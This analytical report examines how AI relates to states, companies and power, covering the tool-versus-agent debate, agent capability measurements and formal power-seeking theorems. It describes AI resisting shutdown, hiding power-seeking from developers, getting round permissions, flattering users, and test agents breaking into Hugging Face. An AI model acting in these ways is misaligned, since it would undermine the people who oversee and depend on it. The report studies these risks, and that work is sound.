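Runciman argues that people have been through something like the AI revolution before. From the seventeenth century they built modern states, and later modern companies, to make their lives safer and richer. In many ways it worked. Life expectancy more than doubled, and economies that had hardly grown for millennia took off. The same organisations also fought world wars, exploited colonies and damaged the environment, and they now have the means to kill everyone. He calls this change the First Singularity, after the futurists' name for the moment when AI alters what it is to be human. (He claims only that states and companies "facilitated" it, and he lists science, capitalism and luck among the other explanations people give.)

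He thinks modern states and companies are more like machines than like ancient Rome, because people can copy them from place to place. Denmark and South Korea have little else in common, but the same basic model made both prosperous.

Runciman calls states and companies the "begetters" of AI, because building it took their money and power. AI therefore enters a world that already has powerful artificial agents, and he expects the outcome to depend on how states, companies and AI systems deal with one another. States and companies may fight over who controls AI, and China, the United States, the European Union and India are already taking different approaches. States and companies might also cooperate with each other, and with AI systems, in ways that leave people out. Neither has yet entirely escaped its human origins and make-up, but Runciman fears that thinking machines could change that.

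Runciman goes too far when he predicts that the "merely human" will be relatively powerless to affect this future. By his own account, states and companies consist of human beings, and a minister who decides whether a company may export its chips has considerable influence over that future. But Runciman is right that asking whether AI will serve or rule "us" leaves out the states and companies that own most of it.

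### List's parallel and its limits

List bases a similar comparison on his definition of agency. A company and an AI system can both meet his three conditions, so he suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. Both kinds of agent have to combine information from different sources, keep their judgments reasonably consistent, and revise them when their surroundings change.

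List limits the parallel to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions or operate fairly freely in uncontrolled surroundings, such as driverless cars and some medical, financial and military systems. A robotic floor cleaner or an automated train in a tunnel creates no new kind of risk, and he says that some of these weaker systems "might be best viewed as advanced tools". Yet a floor cleaner that maps a room and steers round the chairs also seems to meet his conditions for agency. It differs from a driverless car in how much it can do and how much harm it can cause, so for List the line between a tool and an agent looks like a matter of degree.

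List cares about the parallel mainly because of what it implies for responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety procedures, but no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the scale of the disaster. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List thinks that AI can produce similar gaps, and that companies may find them convenient. A company could hand its riskiest decisions to an AI system and afterwards plead that "the algorithm did it". This would increase the company's power, because it could act with less risk of being held responsible.

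He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible for what the system does. Whichever is responsible might need assets or insurance to pay fines. If the system itself had to pay, it would have to own something, and ownership is one of the things that made companies powerful. Making the legal representative pay avoids this problem.

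### Members who can refuse

For questions about power, the main weakness in comparing AI systems to organisations is that organisations have members, while an AI system has only designers, owners and operators. A company can do nothing unless some of its people do it, and they can refuse, resign, or leak documents to a newspaper, as Daniel Ellsberg did in 1971 with the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. Mumford had seen the same dependence on people's cooperation in the human machines of ancient kings.

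List accepts this difference. He says that people make up a group agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist, much as parents help cause their adult children to be who they are. He thinks AI systems could become even more autonomous than group agents, since they may need little or no human input once they are running. The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä disagree with List about much else but agree with him on this point. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they write that human groups always remain under their members' control, while robots at some point become able to act without continuous human control.

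"Always" is too strong. A junior clerk in a ministry does not control it. She has a small veto, which matters only if enough of her colleagues use theirs. Some people cannot use even a small veto. Runciman says that employers in Qatar treated the migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup more like construction materials than like participants in a shared enterprise.

Developers can train an AI system to refuse certain orders, but the developers choose which ones, and copies of one model will tend to accept or refuse the same things. An organisation that replaces its clerks with AI agents may therefore lose a check on its leaders, since human clerks may object for many different reasons.

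AI is easier to deal with than a state in another respect. Erskine notes that punishing a state, for instance with sanctions, can hurt the people in it, and that this limits how harshly others may treat it. Dismantling a machine doesn't raise this objection, although it could still harm someone who relied on the machine, such as an elderly person with a care robot. So an AI system may be harder than a state to resist from the inside but more acceptable to shut down from the outside, as long as people are still able to do so.

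### Agents without responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä are willing to call both groups and robots agents, but they argue that neither are morally responsible for what they do. A group's members give it its purpose and choose how it makes decisions, and it acts only through their intentional actions. If the group's view differs from theirs, as the bakery's did, it is because they wanted a procedure that could produce that result. The members therefore remain responsible for what the group does.

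Robots need a separate argument, because they can act without people. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They borrow a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an academic who works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth values many things above work, until their dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth now lives and reflects just as Ann does, but Mele says only Ann is autonomous, because of how each came by her values. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like Beth. Even a robot that learns must start with some goal, such as a reward to maximise, or it would do nothing. Its engineers give it that goal, and it cannot get rid of it.

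But people also start with desires they didn't choose, such as hunger. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only certain kinds of outside influence undermine autonomy. They also say that the influence need not come from another agent, so it is hard to see why evolution should be exempt. Their stronger argument is the example of a mercenary who comes to regret the killing, gives up nearly all his old values and becomes a peace activist. If people can do this and robots can't, that is a real difference, but it is a difference in ability, and Hakli and Mäkelä had set out to show that ability isn't enough.

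In a later article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they also reject the idea that people and robots could form a hybrid group that is itself morally responsible. Their view would rule out blaming a "human-AI team" instead of the people in it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) opposes List more directly and denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap at all.

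Erskine counts most states and multinational companies as moral agents, because they can deliberate, reflect on what they have done and change their own rules. She doesn't count current AI systems, because they cannot evaluate and revise the code that guides them for reasons of their own. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself, is autonomous only in a very weak sense. She concludes that such systems are tools of the people and states that use them. This doesn't follow, because a guard dog isn't a moral agent either, but it has its own goals and may bite its owner. If AI systems cannot bear responsibility, there is good reason to hold their owners responsible, but the owners may still lose control of them.

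### Two proposals from 2026

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think governments are wrong to regulate AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about how AI functions in society and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious or a person. They define an actor as something that others must organise their behaviour around, whose outputs they treat as decisions, and which they cannot easily bypass or override. One of their examples is a fraud-detection system that prompts a bank to freeze an account.

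The definition is too broad because it also covers traffic lights. Drivers organise their behaviour around them, treat a red light as an instruction and cannot override it, but nobody thinks traffic lights rival the state. The paper excludes markets because they are not distinct entities with identifiable outputs, but traffic lights are, so this test does not exclude them.

The paper proposes a system of checks and balances modelled on the American constitution. The state can check AI with laws, bans and kill switches, enterprises can limit its capabilities, and people can refuse to use it. AI can constrain the others, for example by moving faster than regulators. To stop any of the four from dominating, the paper suggests letting communities veto AI systems locally, making an AI system's decision-making authority expire unless somebody renews it, giving independent inspectors the power to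 demand evidence, and keeping AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum.

James Madison, who inspired this design, expected each branch of government to resist the others because the ambitious people in it would want to keep their powers. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026), an independent researcher who writes about authority in large companies, argues that AI agents have no such ambition. Shariff starts from the sociologist Max Weber's point that having the right to give an order is different from getting people to obey it. People in organisations persistently create a gap between official authority and real influence. An AI agent, Shariff argues, pursues whatever objective it is given and has no interest in authority for its own sake. That makes it "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, its permissions and the data it uses to check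 what it is allowed to do.

An AI agent might pay a company's invoices but need a manager's consent for anything above $500. If an engineer raises the limit to $50,000, the manager loses most of her say over spending, even though the organisation chart stays the same. Shariff wants companies to track who can make such changes and to have somebody independent, such as a board's risk committee, oversee them. Shariff's framework also includes a score for how far actual authority departs from documented authority, though Shariff has not yet tested it in an organisation.

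Some of the cases in *The Digital Gorilla* fit Shariff's account better than its own. In 2020 the British government cancelled exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades instead. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government dropped it and went back to teachers' assessments. Amazon likewise scrapped a recruiting tool that downgraded CVs containing the word "women's". Neither system did anything to stay in use. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves say that AI's legitimacy is entirely borrowed from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it.

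Those systems only graded or ranked people, but an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself can act in many more ways. Shariff asserts that AI agents have no interest in authority but doesn't test the claim. Even if it is true, an agent might still acquire authority because having it helped with the task. An auditor who checked only who had set the permissions would miss an agent that had found a way round them.

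## Arguments on whether AI will stay a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued that developers of advanced AI might not need to build agents. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a small Californian organisation that worked on making future AI safe. Its researchers worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They assumed that AGI would be an agent, and Karnofsky thought they had never justified this. He and his critics made predictions that can now be compared with what developers have built since.

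### Karnofsky's map software

In a passage that the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, Karnofsky uses Google Maps as an example of a tool. The program scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then shows the driver the best one. If she doesn't like it, she can change the settings or take another road. Karnofsky says the program has no reason to trick her, because it isn't trying to maximise anything by getting her to follow its advice.

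He describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then reports that action to the user, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution.

Karnofsky believed that a tool AGI would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". His main evidence was that practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did.

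He also considered whether rival teams might release agents to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that security measures should stop them. Companies now routinely release agents as products, whereas he treated releasing one as a rare act of recklessness.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that Karnofsky was wrong about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, as do factory robots and high-frequency trading programs when they act. Yudkowsky's explanation is that getting human advice is often more trouble than it is worth. He added that people notice the programs that prompt them for a decision and overlook the rest.

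He also doubted that a tool would be as safe as it sounds. Suppose a program recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user cannot tell by looking whether the protein will fold as predicted, so she has to trust the prediction or test it in a laboratory. Many plans are harder to test than proteins. Programmers could require explanations that people understand, but the program would need a rule for choosing among explanations, and that rule might favour the wrong ones.

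Yudkowsky borrows a reader's example in which a man asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program predicts that he will certainly die soon. He believes this, despairs and takes his own life, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky could fairly say that a system that chooses its output for its effect on the user isn't the sort of tool he meant, since Google Maps doesn't choose routes for their effect on the driver's mood. Chatbots are a harder case for him because developers adjust them partly according to which answers people rate highly, and some have become sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who defend the tool view, say that some of the resulting harm surprised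 most observers. A system that only produces text can evidently influence people in ways its makers didn't intend, though flattery is poor evidence that the system is pursuing power.

### The plan to use the tool as an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a very good planning program could recommend may be to let the program carry out the work. The best plan makes the best use of the controller's resources, and the program is one of them. A shopkeeper who asks how to spend less on stock might learn that the cheapest method is to let the program place the orders.

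One reader objected that a tool does what somebody asks and then stops. Google Maps, for example, doesn't give people the route to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a program that stops after suggesting a plan can still suggest one that would turn it into an agent. He admitted that he didn't know how far his simple example applied to real systems.

The shopkeeper can refuse the plan, but she probably won't if it would save her money. Another reader asked how people would avoid making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This concern is stronger than Armstrong's because it requires no assumption about what the program would recommend.

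### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will be worth more than tools because they act without waiting for approval. Gwern also argues that agents will become more capable because they can choose their own data and computations.

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a machine's share of the total time is *p*, and the machine becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

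1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, this never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). Suppose a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Then *p* is one half, and even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. A rival firm that dispenses with the approver has no such ceiling.

Chess shows how people can come to introduce errors as well as delays. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play together, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

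Gwern adds that people usually want a result and settle for advice when they can't get one. A driver, for example, wants directions only because she wants to reach her destination. Regulation and the fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

The claim about capability is less obvious. Gwern's examples include experiments in which earlier results determine what to measure next. An adaptive medical trial, for instance, assigns more patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate. Gwern cites possible gains of 50 per cent or more over splitting patients evenly between treatments. An AI system that chooses its own training examples could benefit in the same way.

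Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when it should do nothing. It also compares the best possible systems of each kind, so it is little help in predicting which kind developers can build first or most cheaply.

Many of Gwern's other examples concern choices inside a calculation. Gwern counts an attention mechanism, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, as a kind of action. But a translation program that gives some words more weight than others still only translates, and doesn't gain power over anybody. Evidence that such choices make AI more capable therefore doesn't show that capable AI has to act in the world.

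### Services and predictors

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single mind with goals. Each service does a bounded job with limited time and computing power. One might design a circuit while another tests the design, and some would develop new services. He argues that the collection could match a general agent without any part having a lasting goal in the world. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the report illustrates the idea with Google Translate, which could become superhumanly good at translation and still be only a translation app.

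Gwern's proof doesn't refute this, because it compares one agent with one tool. But when the services have to work together, a person or a program must decide which service to call next and what to do with the result. If a person decides, Amdahl's law applies again, and if a program decides, the collection has become an AI agent.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied to Gwern with a different argument. He accepts that agents have their uses and that people will build them, but argues that a predictor will do most of an agent's intellectual work, because training a model to predict a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. His example is GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He estimates that 99.9 per cent of the computation went into training it to predict text, and a light "adapter" then made it a useful chatbot.

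### What developers built

For several years the tool view looked right. GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023 learned mainly by predicting human-written text, and most people used them in a chat window, much as Karnofsky had imagined. Most of the researchers he had criticised hadn't expected a system that only continued a text to have such general ability.

But turning a tool into an agent proved very easy. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, a programmer published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in a loop, though it often got stuck. In 2025 the large AI companies began to sell agents that worked much better, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write programs, run them and correct their own mistakes. Karnofsky was right that AI could be built without the execution step, but he underestimated how many people would want to add it.

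METR, a non-profit organisation in California, measures the length of the tasks that such agents can complete by themselves. Its researchers collect tasks, mainly from software work, and estimate how long a skilled person needs for each. An AI agent then attempts the tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The "50 per cent time horizon" is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

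In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out 29 months later. The horizon therefore doubled about six times, or about once every five months. METR estimated a faster rate for the period since 2024, with the horizon doubling every 89 days. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

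METR's time-horizon measure is nearing its upper limit. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June 2026 it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A correction in March had already lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The measure also uses a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for most jobs, and tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than most work. Even so, measurement error cannot explain an increase from a few minutes to many hours, so the growth itself is hard to dispute. But the horizon measures only an agent's ability, and what the agent can do in practice also depends on the access people give it, for example to a bank account.

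Gwern's economic claim has therefore held up well, at least in software. The claim about capability is harder to judge. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and many models use more computation on harder questions, as Gwern expected. But developers nearly always start from a model that learned to predict text. That supports Barak's view, although his figure of 99.9 per cent describes a model from 2022. The two disagree less than it seems, since Gwern also calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

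The separate services Drexler described are harder to find, because the same model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a holiday. Companies sell the model's work in bounded jobs, as he expected, but a customer can link those jobs with a few lines of code.

### AI as normal technology

A defender of the tool view can accept all this and still deny that AI will gain power for itself. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes that case. It calls AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of" and compares it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming actors in it. The essay offers this view as both a description of AI and advice about how to treat it.

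Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Those who fear superintelligence expect AI systems to gain power as they become more capable, and try to ensure that powerful systems have goals people would approve of. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing, but they want to prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

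The distinction between intelligence and power is sound. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But the example is less reassuring than it seems, because somebody in the right position can gain a great deal of power without being a genius. Stalin rose by controlling appointments in the Communist Party, much as Michels's officials took over the parties that had hired them. Presumably an AI agent could gain power this way too, if an organisation gave it such a position.

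Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether AI stays a tool depends almost entirely on whether people can control it. They borrow most of their methods of control from existing engineering. An agent should have access only to what its task requires (the security principle of "least privilege"). Circuit breakers should stop it when it crosses a set limit, and people should be able to reverse what it does. Auditors can test it before anyone relies on it, and monitors can watch for unusual behaviour afterwards.

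However, Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. They think this would remove most of the benefit of automation, so either the person would start approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor would win. Gwern makes nearly the same argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a tool is therefore quite different from Karnofsky's, because it can include a system that carries out many steps by itself within limits that people set. In this report's terms, they are defending controlled AI agents.

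"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that human work will increasingly consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. It also expects businesses to want this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Its main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which the paper describes as cautious, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

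Car crashes are a favourable case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because crashes are public and the police know whose car was involved. A bank where lending decisions slowly pass from staff to software may never have an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, though armies have some of the strongest reasons to remove slow humans from the loop.

Their case for gradual change is stronger. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Hospitals are careful with AI for good reason. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, cites the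 Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55 per cent more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are easier to test. They say that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This comes close to contradicting the persuasion prediction but doesn't, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected, people often give to charity willingly. Still, it would be rash to rely on that prediction when designing controls that depend on a human supervisor's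 judgment.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects of AI may arrive slowly at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. The essay is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. The guide answers that "normal" was never supposed to mean mundane or predictable, and that calling AI normal is a recommendation to treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

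*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when machines replaced muscle power and people moved to work that used their brains. If machines now do the brainwork as well, it isn't clear what work will be left for people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify tasks and control AI, but supervising is also brainwork, and they themselves suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones. The same competition that removes people from doing a task could eventually remove them from supervising it.

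In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on limits outside the AI system. A hospital's rules or a shortage of test data won't disappear because a model has improved its own design. They also say that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals doesn't seem particularly hard. That claim became harder to accept in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as METR reported in August. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-in resulted from bad engineering and that proper isolation would have prevented it. But OpenAI made this mistake despite having strong reasons to avoid it.

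They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve AI with little human help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that this "is starting to happen across the industry". But OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that same month that people still set its research priorities.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a single company whose agent controlled almost every consumer device would be a bigger problem than any accident the agent might cause. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence.

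### Building tools on purpose

If competition favours agents, people who want tools will have to choose them deliberately. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would use those theories to answer questions and give the probability of each answer. The system would treat a text as evidence about the world rather than learn to imitate its author, because a system that imitates people may also imitate their goals.

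Bengio's group would also use Scientist AI to guard AI agents. Before an agent deleted a company's records, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the agent could proceed only if the estimate fell below a set limit. This avoids the delay of human approval, so it answers part of Gwern's economic argument. But in proposing a guard, the group accepts that there will be agents. Whoever sets the limit also decides how much risk everyone else must bear.

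Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, would allow AI systems some autonomy but objects to those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes may be highly intelligent but narrow, and a driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre counts such systems as tools as long as people can reliably control them. He wants governments to limit the computing power used for the largest models, to prevent anyone from building a system that combines all three properties.

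Competition is the obvious objection to both proposals. A company that sold only answers would probably lose customers to one that sold finished work, and its restraint would then give power to a less careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such races are hopeless. American steamboat and meatpacking companies were once able to compete by neglecting safety because other people suffered much of the harm. Regulation ended the race by making the companies bear the consequences.

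Agents would be harder to regulate than steamboats. Anyone with access to a capable model can write the loop that turns it into an agent, so rules about how developers train models would not be enough. Limits on computing power are more practical, because large data centres are expensive and difficult to hide. But states would have to inspect one another's data centres as well as those of their own companies, and each would be tempted to exempt its army.

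Such limits would also give power to whoever enforced them. Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence require concentrating power in companies and governments. A state that could stop everyone else from building agents while it ran its own would have a great deal of power over other people, even if its agents did only what it asked.

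## Mathematical models of power and empowerment

It is hard to say who gains power from AI without a way to measure it. Several research groups measure *power to* as the range of outcomes an actor can bring about. They usually describe the world as a Markov decision process, a model that is always in one of a set of possible states. The actor picks an action, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each next state. The actor can be a robot or a person, so the same formula can measure an AI system's power or its user's.

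### Empowerment as channel capacity

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv borrowed a measure from communications engineering. An engineer can calculate the capacity of a telephone line, which is the most information it can carry from one end to the other. Klyubin and his colleagues treated the world as the line, with the actor's actions going in at one end and a later state of the world coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

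*E*(*s*, *n*) = max over *p* of *I*(*A*; *S′*)

Here *s* is the current state and *n* is the number of actions the actor takes. *A* is the sequence of actions, *S′* is the state after the last action, and *p* gives each sequence a probability. *I*(*A*; *S′*) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which learning the actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the resulting state. The formula uses whichever *p* makes this number largest, because empowerment measures how much the actor could influence the world, not how much it does. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the actor can reach in *n* steps.

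Researchers first used the empowerment measure to motivate machines. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes it as a drive that could lead an agent towards more complex behaviour. Researchers only later thought of giving an AI system the goal of raising somebody else's empowerment.

### The two doors

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a single room. The right door leads to a hub, from which the robot can enter any of three other rooms. Once it enters a room, it stays there for good.

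At the hub, the robot can reach three rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Behind the left door, it can reach only one room, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If a revolving floor in the hub threw the robot into one of the three rooms at random, its empowerment there would also be zero, because its choices would not affect where it ended up.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring in goals. They define power as how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals:

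Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, *R*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R* is a reward function, which expresses a goal by giving every state a number. *V* is the total reward the agent would collect from state *s* onwards if it acted optimally. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

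Suppose each of the four rooms has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reward in the left room averages 1/2. The best of the three rewards reachable through the hub averages 3/4, which is the robot's power at the hub. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a robot that cares only about where it ends up should go through the hub in three cases out of four.

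| | Left room | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| **Empowerment** | 0 bits | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| **Power (average best reward)** | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| **Chance that the best room is there** | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The measures agree about which place is better, but they sometimes behave differently. Empowerment depends on how many steps we look ahead. In the hall, it is 1 bit for one step and 2 bits for two. Turner and colleagues give an environment where empowerment alternates between odd and even numbers of steps, so it never settles on a long-run value. Their own measure avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the range of goals it uses.

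### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The result doesn't depend on those uniform rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the rooms in 24 orders, and the highest number is behind the hub in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. For any reward function, they rearrange which states get which rewards and count how many arrangements favour each action.

Their proof relies on symmetry. The rooms behind the hub include a copy of the single room behind the left door. Swapping the left room's reward with that of a room behind the hub turns every arrangement that favours the left door into one that favours the right. At least as many arrangements therefore favour the right door as the left, and the hub's two extra rooms mean that more favour the right.

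The main theorem extends this to any environment with a fork of this kind. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future ends up in the larger set of options. Shutdown works like the room on the left, because it leaves the agent in one state for good, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many others. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, being eaten by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open.

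This is not true merely by definition, because gaining power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads towards three final states and another leads more directly to two of them. The first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is the best choice two times in three.

The theorem assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can see all of it, and that the agent always acts in the best possible way for its reward function. Turner and colleagues say that trained systems are rarely optimal and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. The two-door building doesn't show this, because nobody loses anything when the robot chooses the hub.

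### Whether random goals tell us about trained systems

Developers don't draw goals at random. If they train the robot to go to the left room, it makes no difference how many other reward functions would have sent it to the hub. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Turner has since raised a further doubt by arguing that trained systems don't optimise reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and the resulting system need not have reward as its goal.

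Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) addresses the objection that real systems aren't optimal. It extends the result from perfect choice to many imperfect ways of choosing, provided that changing some setting can redirect the system from one outcome to another. If more outcomes require power than don't, most settings lead to power, though developers still choose the settings.

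*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) takes training into account. Many goals would have produced the same good behaviour in training, and developers can't tell which one the system has learned. The paper assumes that training picks one of these goals at random, and argues that under this and other assumptions the incentive to seek power persists in new situations.

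The example of the two doors shows how much the result depends on that assumption. If training offered the robot only the left room and one of the hub's rooms, and rewarded it for choosing the left, the hub would be best for half of the goals that fit this training, instead of three quarters. If training had compared the left room with all three, the hub would never be best. Training can therefore weaken or remove the tendency, depending on how much of the world it covers. Nobody can train an agent on every situation it will meet, so the reply has some force, but there is no particular reason to think that training is equally likely to produce each of the goals that fit.

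*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a different reply, which doesn't assume random goals. Training may directly strengthen power-seeking, because gaining power often leads to results that developers reward. Punishing the power-seeking that developers notice could then teach a system to hide it. This seems the most plausible route to power-seeking, because people learn office politics in a similar way.

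The philosopher David Thorstad objects to what people infer from such results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

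He is right that the theorem does not establish his last claim. His evidence that AI systems will have such scruples is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. An answer to a hypothetical question tells us little about what an agent will do during a long task with real permissions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an intermediate position, arguing that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of near-absolute power. That makes sense, because a little power may help with some goals and get in the way of others, whereas almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can stop you.

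### Making human power the goal

If AI systems tend to increase whatever power their goals call for, developers could give them the goal of increasing people's power. This would let them help people without knowing exactly what they want. For example, a helper could open the door to the hub whichever room its user wants to reach.

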